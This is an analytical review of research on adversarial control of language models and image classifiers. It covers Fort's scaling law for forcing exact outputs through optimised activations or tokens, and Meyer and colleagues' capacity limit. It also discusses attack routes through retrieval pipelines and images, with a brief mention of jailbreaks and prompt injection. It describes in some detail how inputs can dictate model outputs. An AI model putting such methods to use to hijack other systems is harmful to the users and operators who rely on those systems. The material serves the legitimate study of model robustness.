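For Pythia-1B, Meyer and colleagues estimate r at about 65.7 and set ε to 2⁻¹⁰, the gap between 1 and the next 16-bit number. This makes p* about 17 and the limit about 2,234 tokens per vector. But a 16-bit number can't hold 17 bits. p* comes out too high because the calculation applies the fine spacing near 1 to the whole range, whereas floating-point numbers get further apart as they grow. Using 16 bits instead gives a limit of 2,098 tokens.

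### Comparing the ceiling with experiment

Meyer and colleagues tested how close models come to this limit by encoding texts in one to five vectors, using 3,000 optimisation steps. They then let the model generate freely and counted an attempt as successful only if it reproduced the whole text exactly. For each number of vectors, they found the text length at which half the attempts succeeded.

This length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation on book text and 99.5% on random tokens. Fort scored individual tokens, which left open whether the linear law holds for exact outputs. These experiments show that it does, at least for up to five vectors.

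In their conference slides, Meyer and colleagues plot a slope of 137 tokens per vector for Pythia-1B, with an R² of 0.998. Fort's κ for Pythia-1.4B, which has the same d, is 128. The plot doesn't specify the kind of text. Another slide gives 261 for the same model, apparently on books, so 137 is probably for random tokens, which Fort also used as targets. If so, χ is about 15 for Pythia-1B, compared with 16.3 for Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1B has fewer layers, so the similar values suggest that depth matters little.

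The agreement is partly luck, because Meyer and colleagues used a stricter criterion than Fort but searched for ten times as many steps, and these two differences roughly cancel out.

Their published comparison between theory and experiment uses book text:

| Model | d | Measured tokens per vector | Limit ÷ measurement | The same with a refined limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 90 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
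| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 111 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 261 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 896 | 71 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 138 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 640 | 45 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

(The slides give the last two slopes in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with the ratios. For Pythia-1B, the ratio implies a slope nearer 288 than 261.)

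The ratio of the limit to the measurement corresponds to χ. The simple version of the limit is within a factor of 10 of the measurement only for the Pythia models, and the refined version is still outside that range for two models, although the abstract describes the limit as tight to within a factor of 10 across architectures. The slope is roughly proportional to d among the three Pythia models, but between the two Qwen models it rises by only 12% while d rises by 71%.

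Meyer and colleagues got 138 tokens of book text per vector from Llama-3.2-1B, less than a third of what Kuratov and colleagues had earlier got from the same model. The later study's stricter criterion and shorter search may be responsible, but results for the Pythia models did not drop under the same conditions, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

### What the theorem leaves open

Like the count for Fort's attack, the theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's control but doesn't show that any model comes near it. In Pythia-1B, success drops sharply at a few hundred tokens per vector at most, while the theorem doesn't restrict success below about 2,234 tokens. The drop in the experiments therefore can't be the exponential decay that the theorem predicts, although Meyer and colleagues present the two as consistent. The measured straight lines are evidence for Fort's stronger assumption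 that attacks achieve a constant fraction of the limit.

Counting also doesn't explain why that fraction is so small. A 16-bit vector in Pythia-1B has 2^32768 possible settings, and there are about 2^2140 texts of 137 tokens. That is an average of more than 2^30000 settings per text, yet the search fails more often than not on longer texts. Either the settings are distributed very unevenly, so that many texts have none, or the right settings exist and gradient descent can't find them.

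Meyer and colleagues have some evidence that the sharing is uneven. They sampled 50 million points from the space of the model's final vectors and recorded which token each point would produce. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token took up 81% of the space, and in Pythia-1B the newline took up 25%. The refined limits in the table account for this unevenness and for the different ranges of the individual coordinates, which lowers them by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. They rest on the assumption that successive tokens are independent, and they still leave a gap of 4.6 to 10.8. None of the experiments distinguishes texts that the search failed to reach from texts that no input vector can produce.

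A further theorem shows that, under a stronger assumption about precision, the number of possible outputs is finite however long the prompt is, so the linear law must eventually fail. For Pythia-1B, the formula gives a failure point beyond 10^11000 tokens. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the theorem with models they trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. The models failed abruptly on longer strings, but a limit that remote can't have caused those failures.

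## Reception, practical exposure and the later history of the dimension hypothesis

ICLR 2025 accepted Fort's paper as a poster, the usual format there. Meyer and colleagues later cited it, but neither Kuratov and colleagues nor Mezentsev and Oseledets did.

Fort's essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), posted on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, treats attacks on image classifiers as a small version of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. He argues that adversarial training removes a network's mistakes one at a time, and that this can't keep up as images get larger and the number of classes grows. To show how many mistakes there are, he cites *Multi-attacks* rather than the language model results. LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Adversarial Examples (AI)* shows the essay with 101 points and 10 comments. The list has no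 post about the scaling law, though it would miss one that lacked the tag.

### Changes between the two versions

The abstract of Fort (2023) included the sentence "This opens up a new, broad attack surface." The conference abstract omits this sentence, although the introduction still describes multimodal models as a "major threat". The revision is bolder on theory. Its abstract adds that the experiments "greatly extended the empirical support" for the dimension hypothesis and presents the measured laws as upper bounds.

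The war poem is also new. The conclusion of the conference version says that an attacker can control natural language as well as random tokens. However, all the measured success curves use random tokens, so the paper does not test the scaling law on natural language.

Fort also added a plot of all his successful attacks by input and output dimension. The activation attacks fill a region whose edge is close to the line for an attack resistance of 20, and the token attacks have an edge of similar shape at a lower resistance. The plot makes the proportionality easy to see, but a single edge does not show the large differences between models. Fort notes that every success lies well below the line χ = 1. Counting alone rules out nearly all successes above that line when the targets are random, so their absence is not evidence for the theory.

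The conference version omits the 2023 version's remark that tokenisation acts as a defence and its list of three directions for further work, two of which Fort had already partly tried. It still mentions that an attack could start after a later layer instead of the embedding layer, but Fort ran only exploratory experiments of that kind.

### Who can reach the activations

Ordinary users of a language model supply text, which the model turns into tokens, so they can't choose activations directly. Fort names two exceptions.

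An attacker might reach the activations through retrieval, where a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Fort cites a 2022 system by Borgeaud and colleagues that encodes the retrieved passages as vectors, and writes that whoever controls such a pipeline has direct access to the activations. This is true, but an attacker with that much control could probably do a lot of damage without computing any perturbation. Someone who only plants a document in the database controls its text, but not directly the vectors that the encoder produces from it. Many retrieval systems also paste the documents into the prompt as ordinary text, so the attacker can only choose tokens.

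The other exception is multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Fort cites Flamingo, a 2022 model by Alayrac and colleagues, and describes it as placing encoded images among the activations of the text. Flamingo's image vectors actually enter through additional attention layers inside the language model, much as the passages do in Borgeaud and colleagues' system. Fort's experiments differ somewhat from both, because the altered vectors occupy positions in the input sequence. Other multimodal models do insert image vectors into the sequence, so they fit his description better.

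Even there, an attacker who supplies an image controls only its pixels, and so can produce only activations that the encoder outputs for some image, whereas Fort's attacker could set the vectors to anything. Judging by Fort's formula, this restriction gives very little protection. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. At an attack resistance of 20 and 15.6 bits per token, this would be enough to fix about 3,900 output tokens, provided that the encoder passes on enough numbers to carry them. If the attacker may change each value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, about 615,000 bits remain, enough for almost 2,000 tokens.

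These figures are extrapolations, and there is no good reason to expect a resistance of 20 to hold after images pass through the encoder. An encoder learns to keep what an image depicts and discard much of the rest, so many different images may produce nearly the same vectors. Fort's experiments involve no images. Testing the law for attacks through images would require measuring how the length of the forced output grows with the number of pixels the attacker controls.

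The claim that images can steer models that combine vision and language was already public when Fort called the attack surface new. The post "Image Hijacks: Adversarial Images can Control Generative Models at Runtime" appeared on LessWrong in September 2023, eleven weeks before his paper. Fort says his 2024 work with Balaji Lakshminarayanan produced the first successful transferable image attacks on these models. An attacker develops a transferable attack on one model and then uses it on another. Such attacks matter in practice because Fort's method needs gradients, and companies that sell access to a model usually don't share its weights.

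### Tokenisation as a defence

Fort's 2023 remark about tokenisation follows from his bit count, and the protection that tokenisation gives should grow with the length of the vectors. He measured a factor of about 200 between vectors and tokens on Pythia-70M. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 128,256, the theory gives a factor of nearly 3,900.

A token carries fewer bits than an activation vector, which limits the attacker's control per position, but attackers can often use many positions. At Fort's rate of about 8 input tokens per output token, an attacker could in principle dictate about 120 tokens of gibberish with a 1,000-token prompt. Finding that prompt would be hard because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, and this difficulty probably protects models more than the smaller number of bits does.

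Most attackers also don't need to dictate random text word for word. They want the model to answer a forbidden question or follow a planted instruction, and many different outputs would satisfy them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, note that even leading models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Both work through ordinary text, so tokenisation protects poorly against the attacks that people mostly worry about, even though it protects well against exact control of arbitrary output.

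### A different kind of scaling law

Howe and colleagues also studied how attacks on language models scale. Fort varied the number of dimensions and kept the search at 300 steps, whereas they varied model size and the computation used by attacker and defender, across several classification tasks, model families and attacks. They found that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust. Larger models need fewer examples but more computation to benefit from adversarial training.

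The first of these findings is compatible with Fort's theory, in which an attacker limited to tokens needs χ of them per output token, whatever the size of the model. This support is weak, though, because the tasks are so different. A yes-or-no label takes one bit, so at the resistance of 8.3 that Fort measured for token substitution, a single token, with its 15.6 bits, should be enough to flip it. If attackers still have to use a lot of computation to flip such labels, then the size of the space they control is not what limits them, and Fort's law is of little use for predicting their success. The law becomes informative only when the target is long enough to use up the attacker's bits.

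### From input dimensions to perceptual manifolds

Fort's later work on the dimension hypothesis returned to images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", this includes photographs of cats and any patch of coloured noise that the network classifies as a cat above that threshold. Fort had already studied such regions in 2022.

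To sample the manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of random noise and change its pixels, step by step, to raise the probability of the chosen class. They stop once it passes 0.9. From many such samples they compute the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary, weighted by how much they vary:

d_PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

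Here D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours to estimate the number of independent ways to move within the set. This estimate is too low when the number of samples is limited, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

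| Network and images | Pixel values | Natural images, participation ratio | Network's manifold, participation ratio | Natural images, neighbour estimate | Network's manifold, neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

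The standard classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack. The CLIP model matches images to written descriptions, so its manifold for a description contains the images it scores as very close matches. Salvatore and colleagues also gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters as the description. The resulting manifold had about as many dimensions as those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension can't come from the richness of the concept.

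Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. The gap would also explain adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog can't be far from it.

### The ellipsoid argument

They make this precise with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Two random images differ by 1/6 per pixel value on average, measured as a squared difference, so with 3,072 values their expected squared distance is 512. The expected squared distance from a random image x to the ellipsoid is approximately

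(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and each of them contributes its full 1/6. The second covers the directions in which it does extend, where its size makes up for some of the distance. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072. (With those radii the formula gives about 11 at full dimension. It works from an average radius, which makes the distance too small when the radii are very unequal.)

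The formula also shows that dimension alone doesn't determine the distance. If R is close to zero, the expected squared distance is about 512 whatever the value of d, because even a ball of full dimension fills almost no space when it is tiny. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose radii that match the estimated volume of a real network's manifold.

The simplified model also does not bring the regions close enough for a real attack. It predicts a squared distance of 50, or a distance of about 7.1, while an attacker who may change every pixel value by 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates why higher dimension should help the attacker, but the distance it predicts is about four times as large as the invisible changes it is meant to explain.

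### Tests on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that networks with lower-dimensional manifolds are harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a set of strong attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. As predicted, networks with lower-dimensional manifolds had higher robust accuracy, and their manifolds lay further from the images. But even the most robust networks had manifolds of far higher dimension than natural images, and only their few lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that showed signs of matching human perception.

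This result exposes a weakness in the original hypothesis. Every CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and ten classes, so the ratio of input to output dimensions is always the same and can't explain why some classifiers resist attacks better than others. In the language model paper, such differences could be treated as differences in attack resistance. In the new version, they depend on the dimension of the region that the trained network assigns to each class. This version explains differences between networks better, but it no longer gives a formula for how much output an attacker can control, and the linear law for language models doesn't test it.

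The correlation between measured dimension and distance to the manifold may be partly built into the method. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If the search needs only a small change to make the network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples are still mostly noise, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. If the network is robust, the search must change the noise more, and the samples retain less of it. A high measured dimension and a short distance would then both reflect how little the search had to change the noise.

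The confidence threshold also complicates comparisons between standard and robust networks. Standard networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give them 60 to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore picks out ordinary images for a standard network but unusually convincing ones for a robust network. This difference alone could make the robust network's manifold smaller and more distant.

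Even a clean correlation wouldn't establish the paper title's implication that low dimension is necessary for robustness. Networks usually become robust through adversarial training, which could lower the dimension of the manifolds as a side effect. A more convincing test would reduce the dimension by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

The comparison with humans is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues count every image that the network confidently calls a cat but count only natural photographs for people. People also recognise a cat under faint noise, which can point in any of the 3,072 directions. Adding noisy photographs to the human set would hardly change its participation ratio, because faint noise adds little variance, but it would then be possible to move within the set in all 3,072 independent directions.

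Experimental evidence suggests that human categories cover more of the space of possible images than natural photographs do. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, describes a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained networks and showed the altered pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Alterations of size up to 30 also changed what people saw, while random alterations of size 30 had no effect on them. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. A change that leads people to assign an image to another class can therefore be much smaller than the distance to the nearest photographs would suggest, though it is still much larger than the changes that fool a standard network.

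### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that many small changes add up in a nearly linear network. This led them to a single-step attack that moves every pixel by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack often works, which would be surprising if the network's response were strongly curved over that distance. But their idea doesn't explain why two networks with the same number of inputs differ in robustness.

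Other evidence points to imprecise learning in high dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, which Davis also summarises, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most axes the wrong length, so it assigned some points on one sphere to the other. This supports Fort's point that some failures are too rare to find by chance. But the task has only two classes and a simple correct answer, and the errors arose because the network had learned the boundary imprecisely. A network with the same input and output dimensions that had learned the boundary exactly would not make them.

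The most serious challenge comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. An attacker can add such a pattern without visibly changing the picture. To test this, they trained a new network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels, such as pictures of birds that had been altered so that a network classified them as bicycles, and were labelled "bicycle". The new network did well on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about bicycles. If they worked only because the "bicycle" region is close by in almost every direction, training on them should not have helped another network recognise bicycles.

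This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another into choosing the same wrong class, since both have learned the same useful patterns. The dimension hypothesis doesn't predict this transfer. Fort's language model experiments are harder for Ilyas and colleagues to explain, because his targets were random strings of tokens. No pattern in natural text helps to predict a random string, so hidden but useful patterns can't explain how one altered vector forces a model to output a hundred unrelated tokens.
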